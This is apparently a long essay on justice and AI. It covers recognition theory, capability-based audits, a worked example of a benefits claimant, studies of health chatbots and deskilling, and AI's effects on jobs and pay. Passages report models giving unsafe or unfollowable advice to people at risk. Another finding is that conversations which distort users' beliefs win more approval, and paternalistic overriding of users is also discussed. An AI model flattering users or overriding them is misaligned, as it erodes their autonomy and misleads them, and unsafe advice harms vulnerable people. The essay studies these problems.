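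Nancy Fraser, another American philosopher, treats recognition as a part of justice that distribution can't replace. She argues that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that all adults can deal with one another as peers. They need enough resources to do so, and institutions must not treat some kinds of people as inferior. Her example is a black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop for him, a problem that more money wouldn't solve. She also rejects the opposite view, that every economic injustice comes from a lack of respect, since a company may close a factory simply because production is cheaper elsewhere.

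Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, apply Fraser's theory to systems that produce text and images. Researchers can count the outcomes of a loan-decision tool for each group. But a chatbot describes people, imitates them and guesses what they are like, and no formula for group benefits captures what is wrong with a demeaning description. Many developers test whether a system's descriptions of people are accurate. Engelmann and Susser argue that accuracy is the wrong standard, and cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results were roughly accurate for the United States, but they may have strengthened the idea that women belong in the less prestigious job.

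Judging a description by its accuracy also requires someone to decide what the group is really like, and its members may disagree. A developer who surveys a religious community and trains a model on the average answer may leave out the minority's views. Fraser's standard avoids this problem because it depends on whether a description lowers people's standing relative to others, including other members of their own group. It also gives a reason to reject some demands. White supremacists can't claim recognition for their belief that living alongside other races degrades them, because granting it would lower other people's standing.

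Liberals can reply that Rawls's metric already covers status. His primary goods include the social bases of self-respect, and Gabriel relies on this when he says that the difference principle applies to technology that affects people's social standing. Engelmann and Susser note that some theorists treat power, dignity and status as goods that a society distributes like any other. Gabriel also cites Anna Lauren Hoffmann's 2017 review of Rawls's influence on information science. Hoffmann wanted researchers to look beyond distributions and primary goods, but a liberal could answer that many of those researchers applied only part of Rawls's list, because income and error rates are easier to count.

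This reply answers the charge that Rawls forgot about respect. A Rawlsian can object to the triple identity check because it shows people from one district that the city trusts them less than their neighbours. Young's objection is harder to meet. She thought it misleading to treat respect as a share that someone holds, since it exists in how people treat one another. The difference matters if the city offers the district higher benefits in exchange for accepting the checks. If income and the social bases of self-respect belong to the same index, a large enough payment might make up for the humiliation, provided that the checks don't violate a basic liberty. Fraser would reject the offer because the city would still be treating these claimants as suspects.

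Fraser held that her standard "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method" and that people have to settle its meaning through public argument. Engelmann and Susser accept this, but warn that consulting the people affected doesn't by itself give them power. A city that invites claimants to discuss its assistant still chooses whom to invite and what they may discuss, and it can ignore their answers.

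## How can an AI system's effect on capabilities be assessed?

A city can measure how fast its benefits assistant decides claims and how often it decides them correctly, but neither figure shows who is able to claim. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) ask which conversion factors users of medical AI need, meaning what they must already have before a system can help them, and how the system's design deals with those factors. Philosophers and social scientists can work out what users need, but someone also has to trace how the developers' data and technical choices deal with those needs.

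### What users must already have

The main example comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used American tool for predicting patients' health risks. The tool rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, although it did not use race. Its developers had used health spending as a stand-in for need, which sounds reasonable because sick people usually spend more on care.

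Spending reflects need only among people who can already get care. Suppose two patients are equally ill. One has insurance and sees a doctor ten times a year at $300 a visit, so she spends $3,000. The other has no insurance, lives far from a clinic and goes twice, so he spends $600. A tool that used spending to measure need, and predicted spending perfectly, would rate her need as five times his. Checking its predictions against spending records would not reveal the error, which was using spending to measure need in the first place.

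Ratti and Graves treat access to health care as a conversion factor that depends on other factors, such as having a full-time job, insurance and a clinic nearby. The tool's developers assumed that everyone had access. Ratti and Graves conclude that the tool expanded the capability for health of people with access and restricted that of people without it. The claim about restriction depends on what would have happened without the tool. Patients whom the tool passed over lost something if doctors would otherwise have picked them for extra help. If nobody would have picked them, they missed a gain that others received, which may be unjust but isn't the same harm.

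Some of the benefits assistant's assumptions are obvious, such as that claimants own a smartphone, but others would be harder to spot. If the developers trained it on claims completed at the old counter, the data would leave out everyone who gave up halfway, who are the people most in need of help.

### An audit of the design

To show how developers could find such assumptions, Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers customised meals to people with diabetes. An AI tool reads health records and selects the patients who would benefit most. At each stage of building it, the developers make decisions that depend on conversion factors:

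- When they define the problem, they might count only clinical results such as blood sugar. But adults choose what they eat, so the meals also have to fit how patients manage their own health. Patients who can't travel to shops with nutritious food are good candidates. A programme that assumes everyone has a freezer and a microwave would fail people without secure housing.
- When they gather data, they might keep only records that export cleanly and drop scanned documents, which contain gaps and take more work. If the scans come mostly from poorer areas, they have dropped those patients too.
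- When they handle missing test results, they have to guess why a result is missing. The patient might have no transport to the clinic, might be ignoring medical advice, or might be testing carefully at home without reporting it.
- When they build the model, they might merge many variables into a few and lose the ones that show who can reach a doctor.
- When they check the results, they have to compare the meals with cheaper options, such as giving out nutritional advice, and count the cost of missing patients who would have benefited.

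Ratti and Graves propose a four-step audit inside the company:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool.
2. Software searches this account for passages that involve conversion factors, using terms that the auditors have chosen with other experts.
3. Ethicists or social scientists compare those passages with their own research on what patients need. They can also use standard fairness measures to see which groups the tool leaves out.
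4. The auditors and developers hold a workshop to improve the design. They might notice, for example, that judging the meals by patients' own glucose tests assumes a knowledge of one's health that few people have.

They prefer this to checking a tool against broad principles such as autonomy, which a company and its auditors may interpret differently. They also object that developers can pick whichever fairness measure is convenient without thinking about why it matters. Their method is limited because its search depends on what the developers wrote down, and the worst assumptions are often ones that nobody thought to mention. For example, a developer who has always owned a freezer won't list having one as an assumption. The auditors' independent research in the third step is therefore essential. The audit also predicts what will happen to patients, and only observing them as they use the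 service can show whether the prediction was right.

### One claimant's options

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, model what a system does to a single person. They extend Sen's formula for a combination of functionings to

b = f(x; s, c)

As in Sen's version, x is the person's resources, f is a way of using them, and Q is the capability set. But c now stands for personal characteristics such as eyesight or reading skill, and London and Heidari add s for social conditions, such as whether there is a library nearby and whether custom allows the person to use it. They count anything that changes a person's available resources, characteristics or social conditions as an interaction with that person. Closing the benefits counter therefore counts as an interaction even with someone who has never opened the app.

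They also add a list of thresholds, θ, with a minimum for each of Nussbaum's central capabilities. If r(b) gives the level of each capability that an option provides, the person's real freedom is

Q* = {b in Q for which r(b) is at least θ in every capability}

A person must have at least one option that meets all the thresholds at once. Someone who can be either well fed or safe, but not both, has no real freedom in this sense.

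London and Heidari state two conditions that any permissible interaction must satisfy:

- If Q* contained at least one option before the interaction, it must contain at least one afterwards.
- For each of the person's best options beforehand, there must be an option afterwards that serves every one of her goals at least as well. An option is among the best if no other is better for one goal and at least as good for the rest. The goals are those she holds on reflection, which may differ from what she wants at the moment.

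An interaction that passes both tests is tolerable but not necessarily helpful. A speaker that plays music without a phone gives most people what London and Heidari call a weak benefit, because it hardly affects what matters in their lives. They call a benefit meaningful if it also does either of two things. It can improve Q*, so that the person can do better on the basic capabilities and loses nothing there without an equal replacement. Or it can improve her best options, so that at least one is replaced by something better for her goals and none by something worse.

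Suppose Rosa, one of the thousand slow claimants, reads poorly and relies on her nephew. The table rates her ways of claiming from 0 to 10 on two capabilities, with a threshold of 5 for each. Health covers whether she can afford food and rent while she waits, and affiliation covers whether she can claim without humiliation.

| Service | Rosa's ways of claiming (health, affiliation) | Options in Q* |
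|---|---|---|
| Old counter, open every day | At the counter (6, 7) | One |
| Assistant, with post as the alternative | By post with her nephew (3, 4), or by post alone (2, 6) | None |
| The same, plus a helper at the library on Thursdays | With the helper (6, 7) | One |
| Assistant that reads aloud and takes spoken answers | By phone (8, 8) | One, and better |

Replacing the counter with the assistant and the post violates the condition on Q*. Adding the Thursday helper fixes this problem but violates the condition on Rosa's goals, because she looks after her granddaughter on Thursdays. She used to be able to claim and keep that day free, and now she has to choose between the two. The spoken version leaves her Thursdays free and pays her sooner, so it passes both tests of meaningful benefit.

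The verdicts depend heavily on where Rosa started. If she was already too poor to eat properly, her Q* was empty, and the condition on Q* doesn't apply to her. London and Heidari say in a note that an interaction must then at least not push her further down. Their formula for improving Q* compares new options with ones already in the set, so no interaction can pass the test for someone who began with none, although they regard lifting a person over a threshold as the most significant benefit. The health-risk tool satisfied both conditions if the patients it passed over kept the care they already had, however unfairly it shared out the extra help. London and Heidari accept that their model doesn't settle whose interests come first.

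Capability thresholds can vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level. But an official could then lower someone's threshold because she reads poorly, and her shortfall would disappear without anyone helping her. A lower threshold is defensible only where no feasible help would bring the person up to the usual one.

### Five ways to wrong a claimant

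London and Heidari use the model to distinguish wrongs that people often group together as bias or unfairness. In each, one party gets another to act on goals that aren't her own:

- Unjustified paternalism restricts someone's choices for her own good without sufficient reason. The city might give Rosa's nephew control of her account because it thinks she would be safer, although she values her privacy more.
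- Coercion relies on force or a threat that the other party has no right to make. The supplier might threaten to block Rosa's claim unless she hands over years of bank records that it doesn't need.
- Deception controls what she knows about her options. The supplier might program the assistant to leave out the fact that a counter still opens twice a week.
- Exploitation uses her for someone else's material gain. The supplier might offer a faster decision in return for recordings of her voice, which it then sells at a large profit.
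- Domination is the general case, in which someone has enough power over her information or circumstances to get the choice they want, whatever her goals. A mayor might use the assistant to steer claimants towards voting for him.

Each of these usually violates the condition on goals by taking away or worsening options that Rosa values. If it pushes her below a threshold, such as the one for health, it also violates the condition on Q*. Interference in trivial matters, such as where someone sits at an event, isn't wrong under the model.

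Exploitation is the hardest to account for in terms of capabilities, because a person can freely accept an unfair offer and end up better off. London and Heidari reply that Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes being treated as a moral equal, so an unfair bargain can push someone below the threshold for that capability. This argument works only if whoever sets the threshold already agrees that the bargain is unfair.

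Paternalism can be justified, as in an example that London and Heidari adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he boards the downtown train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend is justified because he knows what the man wants and that he has missed a fact, has no time to explain, and uses no more force than the mistake warrants. An AI assistant that overrides a user will rarely meet all these conditions, because it usually has time to tell her what she has missed. London and Heidari's more convincing examples are restrictions that people choose in advance, such as software that stops them from sending messages when drunk.

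### The same design, different users

Assessing a real system requires evidence of what it does for different people. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, collected this kind of evidence for tools that answer questions about sexual and reproductive health. They began with the functionings a tool should support, such as choosing a contraceptive or seeking care without shame, and then identified the capabilities and conversion factors these require. They sorted 369 common questions by capability and chose four for a study.

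Twelve people aged 18 to 62 each researched one question with Google Search, ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini, and Layla's Got You, a contraception chatbot that matches keywords to fixed replies. Participants shared their screens, had up to ten minutes with each tool, and then described what they had learned and how much control they felt they had.

An average usability score would not show that the same feature often helped one participant and hindered another. Google's list of separate sources gave one woman a sense of control, but another found it took too much effort to understand. ChatGPT's confident tone led one participant to trust an answer more than she knew she should, while another wanted to check its sources. Layla's frequent advice to see a doctor reassured one woman, but another said that someone with an urgent question would go elsewhere.

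With three people per question, the study can show that such differences exist but not how common they are. The participants were highly educated, and all used the tools in English in the United States. Zhong and colleagues inferred changes in capability from what people did and said during a session of about an hour, and did not follow them to see what they could do later. For instance, they count skimming a page as a constraint on a person's capability for thought, although she may have found what she needed.

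### Advice that people can't follow

The designers of an assistant that talks to millions of people can't anticipate every user's circumstances, so the assistant has to infer a person's conversion factors from what she writes. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this, using 400 short messages from fictional people in over 80 regions, based on reports by United Nations agencies and human rights groups. Each person is formally entitled to a right or service that they can't use, and the reason is never stated. In one message, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. A reader from Afghanistan recognised at once that the Taliban had barred her from school.

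An AI judge scored the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5 on comprehension, feasibility and safety. Comprehension measured whether the model had worked out the person's situation, and feasibility measured whether the person could follow its advice. Safety measured the risk of physical harm and of punishment by family, employers or community, with higher scores for safer advice.

| Model | Comprehension | Feasibility | Tone | Safety |
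|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 2.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.38 | 1.57 | 2.13 | 1.95 |

Every model scored lower on feasibility than on comprehension, by 24% on average. The gap was only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, but its advice was hardly safer than Kimi K2.6's. When a trafficker was forcing a girl to beg in Tehran, one model advised her to negotiate with him over how much of the money she could keep. Two models gave a Filipina worker in Riyadh, whose employer held her passport, a phone number to call for help in leaving. Neither number matched any that the Philippine embassy publishes.

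Iranmanesh and colleagues also found that the higher a model's overall score, the more its tone score exceeded its safety score, a pattern they call "paper empathy". The correlation is 0.96, but part of it arises because the overall score includes tone and leaves out safety. The judge scored safety against the person's full background, including facts that a model might not have been able to infer from the message. This is reasonable for measuring danger, but a low safety score isn't always evidence of poor reasoning.

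The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was also one of the 15 models. A second judge, GPT-5.5, came within one point of it on 90% of the scores compared, though one point is a large difference on a five-point scale. The human checks are more reassuring, since 57 people familiar with the regions read a random sample of 200 messages and correctly recognised the situation in 189.

The invented city would learn little about Rosa from the benchmark. Social and legal barriers are the main obstacle in 341 of the 400 messages, literacy or language skills are in only three, and all the messages are in English. The city could reuse the method more easily than the scores, by writing messages from people who can't read a letter or receive post and asking claimants whether they could follow the assistant's replies.

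### What people can do without the tool

Using an AI system can also change what people can do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on twelve fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

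Some of that gap came from the experiment's design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed 43 people working alone but only six with the AI, since even weak participants could pass by asking it. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap then shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and people working alone solving 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 61% of AI users who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people working alone. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

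These sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and nobody's pay depended on the answers. The experiments show a short-term effect but do not establish whether years of use would weaken a skill. It also matters which skill people lose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation system. Few people would call that a serious loss. If Rosa's neighbour could no longer read a letter from his landlord because the assistant had always explained his post, the loss would affect much more of his life, and an outage could leave him unable to respond. After a year, the city could test claimants with and without the assistant.

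Asking users whether they are satisfied won't reveal such losses. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't their own, or acting against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Training a model to maximise approval might therefore make the problem worse. The researchers could mostly identify only potential harm, because they rarely knew what users did next, and some users may have wanted to defer to the AI.

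People's contentment can be misleading evidence of how well off they are. *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026), a study of online platform workers in Kenya, handles this problem sensibly by using both workers' own accounts and an external standard for decent work. The accounts show how workers' circumstances affect what they gain from a job. A city could likewise ask claimants what they think of its AI assistant and also check whether they can complete a claim alone.

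### Who decides, and who checks?

Assessors have to choose which capabilities to examine, and they can miss harms to those they leave out. Ratti and Graves consider only health, to keep their example simple. An audit of the meals programme limited to health would miss the shame of a patient whose neighbours learn from the deliveries that she is ill. Zhong and colleagues left out Nussbaum's capability for play, although their own list connects it with pleasure and intimacy, which are important to sexual health. They recommend choosing the capabilities with local communities. Ratti and Graves also note that Nussbaum doesn't make clear where her thresholds lie, so an auditor must set a threshold before looking for a shortfall.

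Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that such questions call for public deliberation as well as technical risk assessment. In his framework, participants first agree on procedures, then debate how a system would affect people's freedom, and officials then make a decision they are accountable for. This process is too slow to repeat for every software update, but a city could set the thresholds for its benefits service once and apply them to each new version.

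An auditor also has to distinguish opportunities that people decline from ones they never had. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the people who said they never used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, more than any other group. It would be a mistake to treat their non-use as a lack of access. London and Heidari avoid this mistake in principle by judging the options a person has before she chooses, but an auditor still has to find out what those options were.

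Effects on people who never use a system are easier to miss because most measurement studies recruit users. London and Heidari's model covers these people. Their examples include an older woman whose children install a monitoring device in her home and a job applicant whom software rejects without her knowledge. The city's records would not include Rosa's nephew, who gives up his evenings to read her letters, or people who stopped applying when the counter closed. Fourie cites a review of just over 100 AI safety evaluations, which found that no single one could reliably capture a system's effect on society.

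Developers have the best access to the evidence but also the most to lose from it. An outsider might never learn that a company had discarded the scanned health records, and few people outside Anthropic could have analysed 1.5 million private conversations with Claude. But Ratti and Graves's audit ends in a discussion that doesn't oblige the company to change or publish anything. Outside researchers, not the developer, exposed the flaw in the health-risk tool. Fourie warns that self-regulation can turn rules to companies' advantage.

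Zhong and colleagues suggest that developers publish their assessments and that communities run their own audits. For the benefits assistant, the city could require both in the contract. The supplier would document the design and hand over its records of abandoned claims. Independent testers would then recruit people at food banks and libraries, where they are more likely to meet people the app has turned away, and watch them try to claim benefits.

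## How do the standards judge AI's effects on work, income and access?

Testers who watch people claim benefits can learn a lot about the assistant, but they won't meet the clerks it replaced. Suppose the benefits office used to hire ten trainees a year, most of them straight from school. When the assistant arrives, the city dismisses nobody but stops hiring. Each year, ten young people start work elsewhere or don't start work at all, without knowing that the city would have hired them.

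### Fewer first jobs

The American evidence points to losses of this kind. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how far a language model could take over their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

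Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing ones. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study that dates the fall in job postings to early 2022, before ChatGPT, and attributes it to rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States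 has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict, though the researchers who made it also mention interest rates and the end of a hiring boom.

Two other studies find little or no damage. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a national household survey and finds no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one are included. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to government records up to December 2024. Employers had reorganised many tasks around chatbots, but the estimates rule out any effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

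These findings can all be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey but is absent from the exposed occupation in the payroll data. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones.

### Who gains when novices work faster

A fall in entry-level hiring is surprising at first, because several experiments found that AI helps beginners most. *Generative AI at Work* followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average. The least experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, put the gain for novices in that study at 30 to 34%.

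Making novices faster doesn't necessarily create more jobs for them. If each solves 30% more problems an hour, 77 can do the work of 100, so an employer with the same number of customers needs fewer novices. Their employment rises only if cheaper support attracts enough extra demand.

Experts sometimes gain more from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. They also cite a trial in Kenya in which AI advice helped entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well and harmed weaker ones. *Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and widens them when users have to judge for themselves what to accept. The support agents had an assistant trained on their best colleagues' conversations, whereas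 the entrepreneurs received open-ended advice.

The evidence on pay is mixed. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* reports an analysis of 321 occupations by the asset manager Apollo, which found that pay in occupations highly exposed to AI grew 6.7% more slowly after 2023. The gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and absent in the highest. Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) estimates the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. But the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that average wages had grown faster in exposed sectors than in the country as a whole.

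Part of the conflict may arise because average wages change with the mix of workers. If a firm pays eight senior workers 100 each and two junior workers 50 each, its average wage is 90. If it stops employing juniors, the average rises to 100 although nobody has had a raise. According to The Dallas Express' *The new AI reality*, the Dallas Fed found that exposure to AI went with weaker wage growth in occupations where experienced workers earn little more than beginners, and with modest gains where they earn much more.

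Call centres show what happens to workers with fewer alternatives. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight quarters of decline that coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. However, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing.

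Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies, 768 of them on well-being. Among those that dealt with income, 55% expected AI's effects to be mainly positive. Mainly negative effects were expected by 57% of the studies on inequality and 48% of those on employment. These percentages don't measure how likely the effects are, and 54% of the well-being studies were conceptual rather than empirical. The searches also stopped at the end of 2024, before most of the payroll evidence appeared. The review is more useful for its finding about the economic research, where most studies expect AI to move income from labour to capital and weaken workers' bargaining power.

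### Rawls: prospects over a whole life

A Rawlsian wouldn't treat the 19% gap as an injustice in itself. Many of the young people it affects are would-be programmers with degrees, who are unlikely to be among the least advantaged over their lives. The workers in Apollo's lowest-paid quarter are much closer to the group the difference principle protects.

A bad start to a career can have lasting effects, though. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned less for about ten years. More advantaged graduates recovered quickly by moving to better employers, while the earnings of less advantaged graduates could be permanently reduced. This comparison may understate the harm from AI, because recessions end but firms may permanently change how they use junior staff.

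That difference in recovery matters more to Rawls than the average loss because it widens the gap in prospects between social classes, and he ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle. If a city that hired ten trainees a year stops hiring them, a teenager whose parents know nobody at city hall loses a reasonable chance at an office job. The remaining office jobs may go to people who can afford an unpaid internship or have an uncle in the firm. Under Rawls's ranking, even generous payments to everyone else wouldn't make up for that loss of opportunity.

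AI that makes the poor richer than they were in 2022 still fails the difference principle if a feasible alternative would do more for them. The payroll evidence suggests that using AI to complement workers could be such an alternative, since employment held up where firms did this. Governments might be able to encourage such uses through tax rules, public purchasing or research grants. Rawls's principle identifies the comparison governments should make, but nobody has shown how large the effect of these policies would be.

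### Transfers or ownership?

Suppose AI raises a country's income from 100 to 120 while wages' share of it falls from 60% to 45%. The poorer half of households receive 30% of all wages and own 5% of the capital. The figures below are invented and assume that taxes and ownership don't change the total.

| | Wages of the poorer half | Their income from capital | Transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
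| Before AI | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| AI, same policies | 16.2 | 3.3 | 0 | 19.5 |
| AI, with a tax of one sixth on the richer half's capital income | 16.2 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 30.0 |
| AI, with the poorer half owning 21% of the capital | 16.2 | 13.9 | 0 | 30.1 |

Under the old policies, the country is a fifth richer but its poorer half is worse off. Either reform raises the poorer half's income by about 50%, so a choice between them has to be based on something other than income.

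Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy largely for political reasons. With transfers alone, the richer half still own 95% of the capital, which may let them control the newspapers, the campaign funds and the AI companies. AI strengthens this worry because the ability to strike gives workers some power to insist on a fair share, and they lose some of that power when employers can do without them. Transfers could then become politically fragile just as more people come to depend on them.

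Defenders of transfers can point to pensioners, who can't strike either and who receive large payments in many democracies because they vote. Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. Households short of money may sell their shares, and someone who owns a hundred-millionth of an AI company has no say in how it operates. A public fund that pays every citizen a dividend would prevent those sales but leave control with its managers. Rawls's argument is therefore a stronger case against concentrated ownership than for any particular way of spreading it.

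The ten missing trainees would benefit from either reform and still have no job. Rawls thought that people without long-term security and the chance of meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging to their society. In the introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, he therefore listed among the conditions of a stable society that government should act as employer of last resort, or achieve the same result by other policies. The economist Gene Sperling, an adviser to three American presidents, has reached a similar policy by different reasoning. Irwin and Brown report his proposal to use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose work.

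Rawls also had a reason to resist unconditional payments, because he suggested counting leisure as a primary good, which would mean that someone who chooses not to work already has more of something valuable. He wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied in 1991 that where jobs are scarce, people who hold one have taken more than their share of a valuable asset and owe something to people without one. If AI makes jobs scarcer, his reply becomes stronger, because fewer of the people without work will have chosen leisure.

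### Capabilities: what a payment can't replace

Sen discussed a version of this problem in *Development as Freedom*, when European unemployment was high. He argued that if lost income were the only harm, the state could largely cancel it with income support. But unemployment also damages people's skills, confidence, health and family life, and cuts them off from others. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) tried to separate the effect of lost income from these other harms by following the same Germans over time. Losing a job reduced people's life satisfaction far more than the loss of income could explain. Sen would be cautious about satisfaction scores because people adapt to hardship, but adaptation would normally make such losses look smaller.

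Three of Nussbaum's central capabilities depend partly on work: control over one's environment, practical reason and affiliation. Control over one's environment includes the right to seek a job on equal terms and being able to work as a human being, using practical reason and having relationships of mutual recognition with colleagues. In the notation used earlier, a monthly payment adds options to a would-be trainee's capability set Q, such as studying or caring for a parent, but no option in the set includes being trained, trusted with harder cases and promoted. If that is the life she would have chosen, the payment has not replaced the option she lost.

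This argument can make poor jobs sound better than they are. Someone who reads from a script for eight hours while software times her pauses has little room for practical reason, and a payment large enough to let her leave might increase all three capabilities. Many retired people find affiliation without work, but they usually have a recognised place in society and friends who are free during the day. An unemployed 23-year-old may have neither. How much a payment can replace depends on social conversion factors that a government can't quickly change, such as whether neighbours treat people without jobs as failures.

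The capabilities approach also applies to people who keep their jobs. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite research suggesting that using AI to monitor staff and standardise tasks can reduce workers' autonomy and increase their stress. They also describe the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, who are disproportionately women and people in poorer countries, and whose work is often insecure and badly paid. The Danish finding that tasks changed while earnings and hours didn't is good news if one looks only at income, but judging the effect on capabilities would also require knowing, for example, whether a marketing assistant now writes better copy or spends the day correcting a chatbot's drafts.

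Rawls's metric would capture some of this, since it includes the powers that come with positions of responsibility. A caseworker who used to decide claims and now only approves the assistant's decisions has lost some of those powers. But a cleaner who never had such powers would show no loss in that part of the index when software starts to set the order in which she cleans rooms.

Conversely, an arrangement can meet Nussbaum's standard and fail Rawls's. Suppose a country's AI industry makes its owners enormously rich while every citizen stays above all ten of Nussbaum's thresholds. Her theory gives no grounds for objecting unless the owners' wealth gives them so much political influence that other people's control over their environment falls below its threshold. Under the difference principle, the arrangement is unjust if a different tax system would have given the poorest more. Rawls's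 theory is therefore more useful for judging the shift of income from labour to capital, and Nussbaum's for judging what happens to people in their jobs.

### Is access to AI itself a claim of justice?

AI disadvantages people who can't use it as well as people who lose work to it. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella argued in *"AI for All" Is a Matter of Social Justice* (2022) that justice requires access to AI. She starts from the premise that a just society must put its members in a position to acquire and use certain basic capabilities, and must provide the means of doing so. She then claims that AI is changing what some of these capabilities consist of. She concludes that people now need AI to have those capabilities, and that a society that withholds access to AI withholds the capabilities too.

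The second premise is stronger than the claim that AI is useful. A faster bus is useful, but it doesn't change what it means to travel. If schools set work that assumes an AI tutor, and employers expect reports that a person with an AI model can write in an hour, then being educated or able to compete for a job comes to include being able to use AI. Smith's labourer similarly needed a linen shirt because of what others expected.

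The experiment by Cruces and colleagues gives some support to this. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it. Without AI, the more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations. With an AI assistant, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. When everyone then answered further questions without the assistant, the gap among those who had used it was 0.200. Access to AI therefore narrowed a large disadvantage for people who left school at 18, but much of the benefit lasted only while they had the tool.

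Objectors can accept all this and still deny that justice requires access to AI. If people need AI because institutions have started to require it, the institutions could stop requiring it. The city could give claimants phones and lessons, or it could keep a counter open, but only by keeping the counter open would it respect someone who doesn't want to discuss her debts with a machine. Buccella's conclusion allows for many forms of access, but a person can have a claim to use AI and still have no real choice about using it, whereas a capability includes the freedom to decline.

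Access may also fail to produce the capability. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised average performance. Skill at getting, filtering and checking its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Participants without that skill gained little or even did worse. A set of conceptual maps reduced the spread in results. The finding suggests a compatible addition to Buccella's argument. If people are owed a capability, they are also owed the training and support needed to turn a subscription into that capability, and these cost far more than the subscription.

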